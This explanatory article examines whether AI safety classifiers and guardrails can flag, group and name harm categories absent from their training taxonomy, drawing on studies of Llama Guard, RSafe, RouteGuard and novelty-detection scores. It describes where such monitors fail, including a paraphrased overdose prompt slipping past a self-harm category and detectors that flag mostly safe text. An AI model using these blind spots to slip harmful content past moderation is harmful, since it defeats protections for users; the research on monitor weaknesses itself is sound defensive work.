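# Can safety classifiers discover and name harm categories missing from their training taxonomy?

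## What it means for a harm category to be missing

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail or monitor, is a model that reads a text, such as a chatbot prompt, a chatbot response or a social media post, and labels it "safe" or "unsafe", often with a category of harm. Its developers train it on a harm taxonomy, which is a list of harm categories and their definitions that they fix in advance. New kinds of harm keep appearing after that, so the question is whether a classifier, or software built around one, can discover and name a harm that isn't on the list.

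### How a classifier learns its list

Meta's Llama Guard is the usual reference point. To train it, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) took opening prompts from a public Anthropic dataset and had a language model write responses, some compliant and some refusing. In-house experts then labeled each prompt and each response as safe or unsafe and assigned it to one of six harm categories. Three quarters of the resulting 13,997 prompts and their responses were used to fine-tune a language model with seven billion parameters. In use, the model receives the category definitions along with the conversation. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and lists the codes of the violated categories after "unsafe". The probability of the first word serves as a score, so an operator can adjust the threshold.

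Smaller classifiers often work differently. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes one that gives each of seven harm categories its own score between 0 and 1. It flags a category when the score passes a threshold, 0.5 by default. The system outputs "safe" when it flags no category, and "safe" has no score of its own.

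Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, give the general form of such a model as a function

f: x → {0, 1} × P(T)

where x is the conversation, 0 or 1 is the verdict, T is the taxonomy and P(T) is the set of all subsets of T. Now take an input whose harm is not in T. No correct output exists for it. The classifier can put it under some listed category where it does not belong, or it can call it safe.

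Llama Guard is even trained to label some harmful requests "safe". Inan and colleagues wanted operators to be able to delete categories they did not care about, so for some training examples they removed every violated category from the prompt and changed the label to "safe". A request for help with arson, for example, is labelled "safe" if the category that covers arson has been removed. This is sensible if the operator deleted the category on purpose, but a model that learned this rule perfectly would also label as "safe" every harm that its developers had not thought of.

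Recall is the share of harmful items that a classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Both depend on what the test's writers chose to include. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems and found that the best of them caught 93 to 96% of harmful content at low false positive rates. The test had 100 prompts for each of 11 harm categories, plus 300 benign prompts. Every harmful prompt belonged to a category that was already defined, so a recall of 96% on this test doesn't show how well a system catches harms outside those categories.

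### The illegal-lending example

Suppose a marketplace runs a monitor trained on posts about drugs, weapons and gambling, along with benign posts. Then a new kind of advertisement appears, offering same-day cash with no paperwork. The lender charges interest weekly and keeps the borrower's identity card until the debt is paid. This is illegal lending, and the monitor has no category for it.

The monitor is hypothetical, but a real list of categories had the same gap. *Seeing the Unseen* (Wu, Guo and Mi, 2026) studied illicit promotion on Twitter and in search results using 12 categories, including fraud, money laundering and a catch-all called "others". When a language model described posts in its own words instead, it identified eight kinds of illicit trade missing from the list, including usury.

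Many classifiers first turn a text into an embedding, a vector that represents it, so that texts with similar content lie close together. A loan advertisement may land near the gambling posts, since both promise quick money. The monitor then blocks it, and the gambling statistics rise slightly with no visible explanation. The advertisement may equally land near those of ordinary banks, in which case the monitor lets it through as benign.

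A missing category is a kind of harm that occurs in the traffic but has no entry in the harm taxonomy. A category can therefore be missing from one taxonomy and present in another. Meta's model card *Llama-Guard-3-8B* includes financial crimes such as fraud, scams and money laundering in its entry for non-violent crimes, which would cover the same loan advertisements.

Catch-all categories complicate this definition. The original Llama Guard had one called Criminal Planning, for "miscellaneous" crimes that fitted none of the other five categories, and it covered 3,915 of the 6,769 unsafe prompts. Formally, a taxonomy with such a category is hardly ever missing a crime, and a classifier may well flag the loan advertisement under it. But nobody reading the log would learn from that label that illegal lending had appeared. For discovery, it therefore makes more sense to count a harm as missing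 if only the catch-all category covers it.

### Three things that look like a missing category

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), a paper on image recognition, distinguishes semantic shift, where inputs from new categories arrive, from covariate shift, where the categories stay the same but other features of the input change. A harm category missing from the taxonomy is a semantic shift, while a listed harm expressed in new words is a covariate shift, however strange the words.

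A missed harm is weak evidence of a missing category, because classifiers often miss harms that their categories cover. One prompt in the test set of Waibl and colleagues states a plan to overdose on cough syrup. Automatic paraphrasing turned it into a question about how much cold medicine it would take not to wake up from a slumber. Without the word "overdose", the prompt could almost pass for a question about sleep. Yet anyone who reads the definition of self-harm will see that it applies, so the category is present and a classifier that lets the prompt through has a recall problem. Such problems are common. Meta's model card for Llama Guard 2, which Hugging Face's *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF* reproduces, reports that the model missed about 28% of self-harm responses in Meta's own test, even though self-harm was on its list.

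A harm without its own category may be a subtype of one already on the list. The original Llama Guard list has no separate entry for chemical weapons, but its definition of Guns & Illegal Weapons names them as an example, along with explosives and biological agents. The list therefore covers the harm, but its granularity, how finely it divides its subject, is coarse. That doesn't show that the classifier learned to recognize the harm. The whole weapons category had only 166 prompts in the annotated dataset, roughly three quarters of them for training, and if few or none of those concerned nerve gas, the classifier may behave as though the category were missing.

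A policy change alters the verdict on a text while the text stays the same. *Llama Guard* lists cannabis under regulated substances and forbids help with producing or consuming it illegally. If a legislature legalises cannabis, an advertisement that used to break this rule becomes acceptable without any change in wording. The rule that connects inputs to labels, P(y|x), has changed, while the distribution of inputs, P(x), has stayed fixed. This is the opposite of covariate shift, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines as a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays fixed.

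The definition is harder to apply when the law changes but the traffic does not. Suppose the marketplace has legally carried advertisements for loans at 40% interest for years, and then a new law caps interest at 20%. The advertisements now meet the literal definition of a missing category, because they are a harm in the traffic with no entry in the taxonomy. But searching the traffic for unfamiliar text won't reveal the new law, since the advertisements are the same as before. Someone who follows legislation has to point it out. It seems better to exclude such cases and reserve the term for harms that a study of the traffic could in principle reveal.

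### How one list grew

Llama Guard has had four main versions, and its list of harm categories is a fair record of what developers find they have omitted. Starting with the second version, Meta took the categories from the hazard taxonomy of MLCommons, an industry consortium.

| Version | Categories | New subjects | Rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | 6 | | |
| Llama Guard 2 (2024) | 11 | Privacy, intellectual property, specialized advice | Violence and hate separate; sex crimes and child exploitation get their own entries; drugs and ordinary firearms move into non-violent crimes; weapons of mass destruction get an entry |
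| Llama Guard 3 (2024) | 14 | Defamation, elections, code interpreter abuse | |
| Llama Guard 4 (2025) | 14 | | |

Much of the growth from 6 to 11 categories came from dividing existing ones more finely. Adding specialized advice (medical, legal or financial) was closer to a change of policy. People had surely asked chatbots about their health before 2024, and Meta relabelled its old training data under the new list, so some unchanged texts presumably went from safe to unsafe. Meta knew that defamation and elections were missing, and explains in its Llama Guard 2 model card that it left them out because judging them requires up-to-date facts, which this kind of classifier does not have.

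The remaining category is code interpreter abuse, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on the Llama 3 models, describes as an addition to support tool calls. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* keeps the category on the default list for Llama Guard 4 and gives denial-of-service attacks and escapes from a software container as examples. It is the clearest missing category of the group, because nobody could misuse chatbots in this way until chatbots could run code. Mo and colleagues describe a similar case in which an AI agent deletes a user's emails without permission, which is unsafe but may not fit any conventional definition of harmful content or a cyberattack.

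In Meta's own tests, the original Llama Guard, which has a shorter list of harm categories, scored well below Llama Guard 2. On a test set with the 11 categories of version 2, its F1 score was 0.665, against 0.915 for the newer model. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful.) The older model's false positive rate was only 0.027, so its lower score must come mostly from harm that it failed to flag. Meta attributes the low score to the longer list, and *R-Judge* (2024), a benchmark of safety judgments about AI agents, speculates that the extra categories also explain Llama Guard 2's lead on that benchmark. But Llama Guard 2 also had a newer base model and more training data, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the missing categories.

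The failure was quite different for code interpreter abuse. Llama Guard 2, which had no such category, scored an F1 of 0.683 and flagged 67% of the harmless requests. Llama Guard 3, which had the category, scored 0.885 and flagged 12.5%. A missing category can therefore also show up as many false alarms, when the classifier never learned to tell harmful requests of a certain kind from harmless ones.

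People made every one of these additions, some through committees and others because they were shipping a new product. An operator can add a category to Llama Guard's prompt, but a person has to identify that category first.

### Flagging, grouping, counting and naming

To "discover and name" a missing category takes four abilities, and a system can have one without the others.

Flagging means marking a single loan advertisement as needing attention. The signal may be a verdict of "unsafe" or a high novelty score, which measures how poorly an input fits the known categories. A monitor can produce one signal without the other, for example by blocking the advertisement as gambling without giving it a high novelty score.

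Grouping means sorting the unlabelled pool, the stored traffic in which known and missing categories are mixed, so that the loan advertisements are together and apart from, say, fake investment schemes. Counting means deciding how many new groups there are. Loan sharks and unlicensed lending apps might be one category or two, depending on how finely the operator wants to divide harms. Naming means producing the words "illegal lending", with a definition that a reviewer could apply to the next post.

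Machine learning researchers have studied parts of this problem under several names. *Category Discovery* (He, Liu and Han, 2025) compares the main versions by the data they assume is available. The table below adapts that comparison to the four abilities.

| Task | Data it assumes | What it does with a new category | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-set recognition | Labelled examples of known categories | Rejects its members as "unknown", unsorted | Flagging |
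| Novel class discovery | Labelled known categories, plus unlabelled data that contains only new ones | Groups its members | Grouping; counting in a few methods |
| Generalized category discovery | Labelled known categories, plus an unlabelled pool that mixes known and new | Separates its members from known categories and groups them | Flagging and grouping; counting if the method estimates the number |
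| Zero-shot classification | Labelled known categories, plus a description of each new one | Matches its members to the description | Flagging, once a person has named the category |

Novel class discovery assumes that the labelled and unlabelled data share no categories, a condition no monitor can meet. In the marketplace, the unlabelled posts could include no drugs, no gambling and no ordinary listings such as second-hand bicycles. Generalized category discovery drops this requirement and, of the four settings in the table, comes closest to the monitor's situation. He and colleagues note that only a few methods for novel class discovery estimate the number of new categories, and that most of the others take it as given or deliberately set it too high. None of the four settings involves naming the new categories, although He and colleagues describe a variant, semantic category discovery,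 that assigns names from an open vocabulary.

None of these tasks involves judging whether something is harmful. He and colleagues illustrate category discovery with botanists who sort new specimens into known and unknown species, and for a botanist any new species counts as a discovery. The marketplace will also see its first advertisements for a new phone or a local football tournament. These are as new as the loans, and a method that works perfectly will group them equally well.

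## Recognising an unlisted harm as harmful

A monitor with no category for illegal lending may still block the loan advertisement. It only has to output "unsafe", and the block protects a potential borrower equally well if the monitor logs the wrong category. Researchers can measure how often classifiers flag unlisted harms by deliberately leaving a category out of the taxonomy.

### The held-out-category test

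The experiment starts from a dataset whose harmful items are labelled by category. The researcher removes every example of one category, such as fraud, from the training data, then trains one classifier on what remains and an otherwise identical one on the full data. Both then classify the fraud items in the test set as "safe" or "unsafe". The first classifier's recall on these items measures how often it recognises fraud as harmful without having trained on any, and the difference between the two classifiers' recall measures how much the removed examples help. A classifier that flagged everything would have perfect recall, so recall means little without a false positive rate.

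Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, ran this test on a small classifier that labels a prompt safe or unsafe and marks the words that explain the verdict. Their data came from *WildGuard* (2024), which sorts harmful prompts into 13 named subcategories and a catch-all. They removed four randomly chosen categories together.

| Category | F1, trained on everything | F1, four categories removed | Test prompts flagged, before and after |
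|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 | 39 and 40 of 40 |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 | 43 and 43 of 44 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 | 49 and 48 of 60 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 | 24 and 14 of 31 |

The last column is a reconstruction. If a test subset contains only harmful prompts, it has no room for false alarms, so precision is 1 and

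F1 = 2R / (1 + R)

where R is recall. Solving for R and multiplying by the number of test prompts that *WildGuard* lists for each category gives a whole number, within rounding, in all eight cases. The assumption is therefore probably right.

Scores for three of the categories hardly changed. Islam and Surdeanu call the copyright F1 score "still reasonable" for an unseen topic, but F1 makes the result look better than it is. Recall fell from 77% to 45%, so the reduced classifier missed more than half of the copyright prompts. With only 31 prompts, true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 60%. The paper also gives no false positive rate for the reduced classifier, so it may simply have flagged more prompts of every kind.

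Deleting a category can also leave similar ones in the training data. WildGuard's dataset has a second misinformation category, for falsehoods that cause material harm, and its 1,482 training prompts stayed in. So did the prompts about cyberattacks and those that encourage unethical or unsafe actions, some of which presumably resemble fraud. Copyright has no similar category. The dataset groups it under privacy with leaks of personal and organisational information, but a request for the text of a novel has little in common with a request for someone's home address.

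Deleting a category by its label can also leave some of its examples in the training data. Mo and colleagues relabelled 32,460 conversations from nine safety datasets, including WildGuard's, and found that 35% of the unsafe ones violated more than one category. A prompt labelled as a cyberattack may also involve fraud, and it would remain after everything labelled as fraud was deleted.

*ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a less demanding variant. It randomly deletes categories from the list in the model's prompt and rewards the model for classifying a harmful input as outside the shortened list. Examples of the deleted categories remain in the training data, often labelled by name. Success therefore shows that a model can compare an input with a list, which is useful, but it is weak evidence that the model can recognise harms absent from training.

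### Twelve illicit trades

Wu and colleagues ran the test using in-context learning, which requires no training. They put labelled examples (demonstrations) into the prompt of a general language model and asked it whether a new post was benign or illicit. Each prompt with demonstrations held 64 of them, randomly chosen, half benign and half illicit. For each of 12 categories of illicit promotion, they compared three settings: no demonstrations (zero-shot), demonstrations from every category except the target (excluded), and demonstrations that also had a few from the target (included). The test posts for each category all belonged to it, so the accuracy figures below are recall.

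| Category | Zero-shot | Excluded | Included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 90.1% | 95.5% | 94.6% |
| Fraud | 51.2% | 87.8% | 93.8% |
| Money laundering | 84.9% | 76.0% | 91.2% |
| Surrogacy | 75.0% | 76.4% | 98.8% |
| Advertisement | 72.6% | 62.7% | 91.8% |
| Average of all 12 | 75.1% | 82.6% | 91.9% |

Fraud gives the strongest evidence of transfer. Without demonstrations, the model missed almost half of the fraud posts, but examples of drug sales, hacking and other trades raised its recall to 88%. On average, demonstrations from other categories closed a little under half of the gap between no demonstrations and a full set. But the effect of leaving out the target category varied widely, lowering performance by less than six percentage points for seven categories and by 13 to 29 points for the other five.

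The model did worse on advertisement, which covers services such as search-ranking manipulation, with demonstrations of other harms than with none. The same happened with money laundering and, by a small margin, pornography. Perhaps the demonstrations narrowed what the model counted as illicit to the trades they showed. If so, a longer list of known harms could sometimes make a monitor worse at catching an unlisted one.

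Some of the gains in recall may come from a lower threshold for flagging anything rather than from transfer. The model judged 88% of benign posts correctly with no demonstrations and 84% with demonstrations that included benign posts, so it also raised more false alarms. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues found that just placing the illicit demonstrations last in the prompt made the model flag far more benign posts.

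The model was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which has seven billion parameters and dates from 2023. Much stronger models exist in 2026, so the individual percentages are probably out of date. It is harder to guess whether the gap between fraud and surrogacy has closed.

### The argument for transfer

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that their classifier learned "higher-level semantic signals" of unsafe behaviour instead of memorising the vocabulary of each topic. Wu and colleagues likewise credit characteristics that illicit promotions share. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) gives a similar explanation, "shared harmfulness cues", for a model that learned to block toxic text when its earlier categories were spam and negative sentiment. (That model had some help, since its more detailed prompts included a definition of the new category.) Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

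1. Different kinds of harm share signals of intent, such as secrecy, evasion of the law or a wish to hurt someone.
2. A classifier that trains on some kinds of harm learns those signals, and not just the topics and words of each kind.
3. A new kind of harm carries enough of these signals to push the classifier's score over the threshold.

If all three hold, the classifier flags the new harm.

The categories that failed cast doubt on the first premise. A request for the full text of a novel reads the same whether its author died in 1850 or is still alive, but a copyright violation is likely only if the author is alive. A surrogacy advertisement can read like any other clinic's advertisement, and whether it is legal depends on the country. Some harms seem to share hardly any signal with the rest, and this problem is large enough to need separate treatment.

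Surrogacy is also a problem for the second premise. With a few surrogacy posts among the demonstrations, the model caught 98.8% of the surrogacy test posts, the highest figure for any category, so these posts are evidently easy to recognise by topic. Removing the topic lowers recall by 22 points, which suggests that the model relied more on the topic than on any general sign of illicit intent. Copyright is different, because Islam and Surdeanu's classifier missed almost a quarter of the copyright prompts even after training on such prompts.

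In a case from *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the first premise holds but the second fails. A user wants to move into an abandoned ski lodge to avoid paying rent, and asks how to do it without anyone noticing. ShieldGemma-9B, which Google trained on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, did not flag the prompt. This is only one example, but it contains the kind of plainly stated intent that the argument relies on.

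How much a classifier relies on words appears to depend on its training data. XSTest is a test set that includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process. The classifier that Islam and Surdeanu trained on WildGuard's data flagged 5.6% of the harmless prompts, while the same architecture trained on another safety dataset, AEGIS2.0, flagged 40%. When Islam and Surdeanu hid the word that this second classifier had marked as most unsafe in each prompt, its F1 on AEGIS2.0 fell from 86.5 to 66.7. The masking result alone doesn't prove that a classifier matches keywords, because a human reader might also do badly without the crucial word. Together with the false alarms, though, it makes the claim about higher-level signals look too general.

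Evidence from memes supports the same conclusion. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) reports that a detector scored 80.8% macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes, on new memes from its own dataset. On two other collections it scored 47.3% and 49.8%, about the same as guessing. The collections differ in source and subject as well as in the harms they contain, so the drop isn't due only to new categories. Still, a detector that had learned to recognise harm in general should have scored higher on them.

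The third premise is a matter of degree. Even among harms that platforms already forbid in writing, classifiers detect some much better than others. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested a range of classifiers against Instagram's rules and found an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Hate speech tends to be recognisable from its wording, while a competent impersonator sounds like the person impersonated. An operator can lower the threshold to catch less obvious cases, but this causes more false alarms.

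This suggests that transfer works best when the taxonomy already lists harms similar to the new one. A classifier trained on a taxonomy that contains fraud and extortion would probably detect illegal lending fairly well, particularly if the advertisement mentions keeping the borrower's identity card. It would probably do worse if trained on the marketplace's list of drugs, weapons and gambling.

### What the model already knew

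A more basic objection to these experiments is that the underlying models had already read enormous amounts of text discussing fraud, violence and hacking at length before anyone removed a category. Mistral caught 90% of the hacking posts with no demonstrations. "Unseen" here means only that the category was absent from the last stage of training or from the prompt.

Wu and colleagues' zero-shot setting gives at least a rough measure of this prior familiarity. Islam and Surdeanu have no equivalent, and one would be hard to add because their underlying model cannot classify prompts until it has been trained on some labelled ones. Their near-perfect result for violence could therefore come from what the classifier learned about other harms, or from what the language model had already learned about violence.

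How much this matters depends on why the category is missing. Illegal lending is an old crime that a list-maker happened to leave out. Any language model's training data will include text about loan sharks, and an operator benefits from what the model learned from it just as an experimenter does. The held-out test is therefore reasonably fair for such harms, but it is a poor guide to new ones. When chatbots first became able to run code, there was presumably little text about people abusing that ability, and a test that hides a familiar category from the classifier doesn't reproduce that situation.

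A stricter test would use a harm that first appeared after the model's pretraining data ends. Researchers would search the remaining training examples for members of the category under other labels, and would remove closely related examples in some runs to see how much the result depends on them. They would also include harmless texts on the same subject, such as advertisements from licensed lenders, because a classifier that simply flags texts about loans would otherwise appear to recognise the harm. The test is hard to time because a new harm has few examples at first, and by the time researchers have collected several hundred, the next generation of models may have been trained on text about it.

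### Classifiers that read a policy

Some recent classifiers avoid a fixed list by taking the categories, or a whole written policy, as part of their input. Llama Guard could already do this to a degree. RSafe, the system that Zheng and colleagues built, makes it the centre of the design. It is a seven-billion-parameter model that receives a list of categories, writes out its reasoning about whether the text violates any of them, and then gives a verdict. During training it produces several answers to each prompt, and each answer earns a score

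ρ = α · fmt + (1 − α) · acc

where fmt is 1 if the answer has the required form, acc is 1 if the verdict is also correct, and α sets the balance between the two. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. Nobody has to label the reasoning itself.

Zheng and colleagues tested RSafe on WildGuard's test set, which they had kept out of RSafe's training data. They ran it once with RSafe's default list of 18 categories and once with the test set's own taxonomy in the prompt.

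| Test prompts | F1, default list | F1, test set's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.772 | 0.823 |
| Ordinary wording | 0.845 | 0.899 |
| Adversarial wording | 0.668 | 0.717 |

With its default list, RSafe tied with Llama Guard 3 on the full set. Using the matching taxonomy added about five points, with no further training. The default list comes from widely used benchmarks and very likely overlaps with WildGuard's, so the 0.772 score does not measure RSafe's performance on missing categories. The five-point gain measures the value of having the right list, which somebody has to supply. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that if users cannot identify or describe the category they need, the method's capacity to generalise goes partly unused.

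A system that starts to enforce a category a person has identified is adapting. Discovery requires the system to produce evidence that a category exists before anyone has told it so. The marketplace operator could paste a definition of illegal lending into RSafe's prompt and might get good results the same day, but would first have to learn from some other source that the loan advertisements were there.

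NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5, a four-billion-parameter classifier for text and images, accepts a free-form policy at run time. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 of 0.85 on tests of custom policies, against 0.83 for the best competing system. The classifier's built-in taxonomy also has an entry for economic harm that covers predatory lending. Its developers added the entry because they noticed that the taxonomy they had started from did not explicitly cover such harms.

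Supplying a policy at run time may also help less than it seems to. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) say that a classifier from the gaming platform Roblox generalises to taxonomies it has not seen. It scored an F1 of 79.6% on a test built around Roblox's own 25 categories, which include off-platform solicitation and requests for donations. But its training data included synthetic conversations that language models had written from Roblox's policy document. When the researchers trained it on public datasets alone, the score fell to 20.3%, even though it still received the taxonomy with each conversation. For this taxonomy, at least, most of the performance came from training on the policy in advance. GPT-4o, a much larger general model, scored 66.3%, so general ability may make up for some of the missing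 training.

New harms often also come in new formats. An AI agent that leaks data leaves a log of tool calls, which a classifier trained only on chat messages may misclassify. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found in *UNIGUARD* that PolicyGuard-4B, a specialist in policy violations, did well on its own kind of input but failed on agent logs. They then trained a small existing classifier on 1,000 cases, each rewritten in several formats, from a single prompt to a multi-agent log. Its F1 rose by an average of 45 points on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies. Some failures on new threats may therefore be failures to read the format, which developers can fix without knowing what the next harm will be.

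### Adding an expert for each new threat

Classifiers can also be adapted without written policies. Mo and colleagues propose RouteGuard, which divides the taxonomy into five domains, such as cybersecurity and physical harm, and gives each one its own small classifier, called an expert. A router selects which experts process each conversation. If it selects none, or if none of the selected experts detects a violation, the system outputs "safe".

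When a new domain of threats emerges, developers train a new expert on labelled examples and leave the existing experts unchanged. They then retrain the router on a sample of 20% of the data from all domains so that it learns when to use the new expert. Mo and colleagues simulated this by introducing their five domains one after another. Single classifiers trained on each new domain in turn got worse at identifying categories, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, while RouteGuard kept more of its accuracy. They describe the experiment as a practical adaptation setting, which is accurate because developers need labelled examples of a new domain before they can train an expert on it.

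Before that, the design gives an unlisted harm no special protection. The router's training target for a conversation x is

R*(x) = { i : V* ∩ Dᵢ ≠ ∅ }

where V* is the set of listed categories that the conversation violates and Dᵢ is the set of categories that belong to expert i. For a harm outside the taxonomy, V* is empty, so the target is to call no expert and let the conversation through. A trained router will not follow this rule perfectly, and an illegal loan advertisement might resemble fraud closely enough to reach the expert on non-violent misconduct. That expert has learned to answer "none" whenever it finds no violation from its own list.

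## Recognising that an input fits no known category

If the monitor blocks the loan advertisement as gambling, the operator does not learn that something new has appeared. To detect new kinds of input, the monitor needs a novelty score, and researchers have developed most of these scores for two related tasks.

Open-set recognition assigns each input to a known category or rejects it as unknown, whereas out-of-distribution detection only decides whether an input comes from the same distribution as the training data. On the marketplace, an open-set system would output "drugs", "weapons", "gambling", "benign" or "unknown", while an out-of-distribution detector would output "usual" or "unusual".

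Out-of-distribution detection and open-set recognition treat a gambling advertisement differently if it is in a language the monitor has never seen. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) counts data as out-of-distribution whenever the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs from training, so the advertisement qualifies. An open-set system should still label it "gambling", because gambling is a known category. The standard tests also differ. According to *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, researchers test out-of-distribution detectors on images from other datasets, and open-set systems on categories held back from training. Methods that do well on one test tend to do well on the other, so the scores below are relevant to both tasks. But the open-set test is more informative for a monitor, because two datasets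 differ in many ways besides their categories.

The usual test for text is intent classification, or working out what a user wants from an assistant. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) uses the CLINC150 dataset, which has 150 intents in 10 domains, plus queries that match none of them. *Are Pretrained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (2021) set a harder test by holding back 27 of the 77 intents in a banking dataset, so that the unknown requests were also about banking. Distinguishing illegal lending from licensed lending is a problem of this harder kind.

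### Confidence far from the training data

An ordinary classifier divides up the whole embedding space, including regions where it has never seen an example. *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) calls the space far from any known training example "open space", and measures the danger of labelling it as open-space risk:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 wherever the classifier assigns a known category and 0 wherever it rejects, O is the open space, and S is the whole space under consideration. A classifier that never rejects has f(x) = 1 everywhere, so its risk is simply the share of the space that is open. In an embedding space with hundreds of dimensions, that share is close to 1. A system that rejected everything outside a small region around its training data would have a risk near 0, but it would also reject many legitimate members of known categories. The goal is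 therefore to minimise

R_O(f) + λ · R_ε(f)

where R_ε is the error on the training data and λ sets how much that error counts. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) points out that open-space risk is hard to analyse quantitatively, since the unknown categories are by definition absent from training.

A classifier's confidence can rise simply because an input's embedding lies further from the training data. For example, if a linear classifier's raw scores for two categories differ by 2, the higher-scoring category gets a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 88%. If the embedding doubles in length but keeps the same direction, the difference becomes 4, ignoring constant terms, and the probability rises to 98%, even if there is no training data near the new embedding.

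### The main novelty scores

Most novelty scores need no retraining because they are computed from the outputs of an existing classifier or embedding model. For every score in the table, a higher value means a more novel message. The logit z_c is the classifier's raw score for category c, before it converts scores to probabilities. φ is the embedding of the message, μ_c is the average embedding of category c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how embeddings spread around those averages.

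| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 − max_c [exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)] | How little the top category leads the others |
| Energy | −log Σ_c exp(z_c) | How weak the support for all known categories is, taken together |
| Mahalanobis distance | min_c (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c) | Distance to the nearest category's centre, relative to the usual spread |
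| Nearest-neighbour distance | average of 1 − cos(φ, φ_i) over the k closest training examples | Distance to the closest individual examples |
| OpenMax | probability of an added "unknown" category | Whether the distance to a centre is extreme by the standards of that category |

Suppose the marketplace classifier gives the loan advertisement logits of 4 for gambling, 1 for benign, 0.5 for drugs and 0 for weapons. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7, 1.6 and 1, which add up to about 60. The top probability is 54.6 / 60 = 0.91, so the novelty score is 1 − 0.91 = 0.09. By this measure, the advertisement is a fairly typical gambling post.

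The nearest-neighbour distance with k = 3 is the advertisement's average distance from its three closest training posts. Suppose these are two posts for online casinos and one for a bank, with cosine similarities of 0.64, 0.61 and 0.55. The distances are then 0.36, 0.39 and 0.45, which average 0.40. Whether that is high depends on how far the training posts are from one another. If 99% of the training posts score below 0.35, the advertisement counts as unfamiliar. But if the training data had included hundreds of advertisements from licensed lenders, the similarities might have been around 0.85 and the score around 0.15, and the advertisement would have passed as familiar.

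*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that sets its threshold in roughly this way, which the security company Sangfor runs in production. The system averages over 10 neighbours and keeps messages that score above the 99th percentile of the training data. The threshold is recomputed after each retraining, so a category that the guardrail has learned stops looking novel.

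Energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. Adding 5 to all four logits of the loan advertisement leaves its top probability at 0.91 but lowers its energy from −4.1 to −9.1. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) describes energy as treating the logits like an unnormalised density, a rough measure of how common such inputs are. In the image experiments of *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, energy and the maximum logit did best overall, possibly because unfamiliar images produced shorter embeddings and so lower logits.

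*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenMax, which takes more steps. OpenMax first averages the embeddings of the correctly classified training examples in each category. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the distances of the examples furthest from each average. When a new input arrives, OpenMax uses these distributions to measure how extreme the input's distance is and adjusts the logits of the leading categories accordingly. It also computes an extra logit for "unknown" and applies the softmax to the enlarged list.

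Because the Weibull fit relies on extreme values, a single mislabelled example can dominate it, as Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) note in *GHOST*. This is a worry for harm data, where annotators often disagree. Their alternative records the mean and standard deviation of each embedding dimension for each category. To score an input, it adds up how many standard deviations the input is from the predicted category's mean in each dimension, then divides the top logit by that total. An input whose embedding is unusual for its predicted category therefore gets a low familiarity score, even if the classifier labels it confidently.

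### New categories close to old ones

All these scores work better when the new category is unlike the known ones. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* measured this in 2024 on bird species, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unknown item gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen known one (50% is chance). With the maximum logit, AUROC was 88% for species that shared few visual attributes with the training species and 79% for species that shared many. For car models, the corresponding figures were 94% and 82%.

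Training the classifier on example outliers raised average AUROC for out-of-distribution detection to almost 99% on small image benchmarks. On the birds it lowered AUROC, to 79% for the easier species and 74% for the harder ones. The likely explanation is that the training outliers for the small benchmarks happened to resemble the test outliers. Bisgin and colleagues similarly found that most methods handled the negative categories they were trained on well but did poorly on new ones. A monitor's developers could write examples of imaginary harms to train on, but the gain would depend on how closely those examples resembled the new harms that appeared.

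Results on text are less encouraging. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) fitted several detectors to safe prompts only, so every harm was new to them. At the threshold that catches 95% of harmful items, nearest-neighbour distance wrongly flagged 81 to 94% of safe prompts across six collections of toxic text and hate speech, and energy, Mahalanobis distance and OpenMax each wrongly flagged more than 92%. On BeaverTails, a safety dataset, nearest-neighbour AUROC was 22%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which means that a harmful prompt was usually closer to the safe training data than a new safe prompt was.

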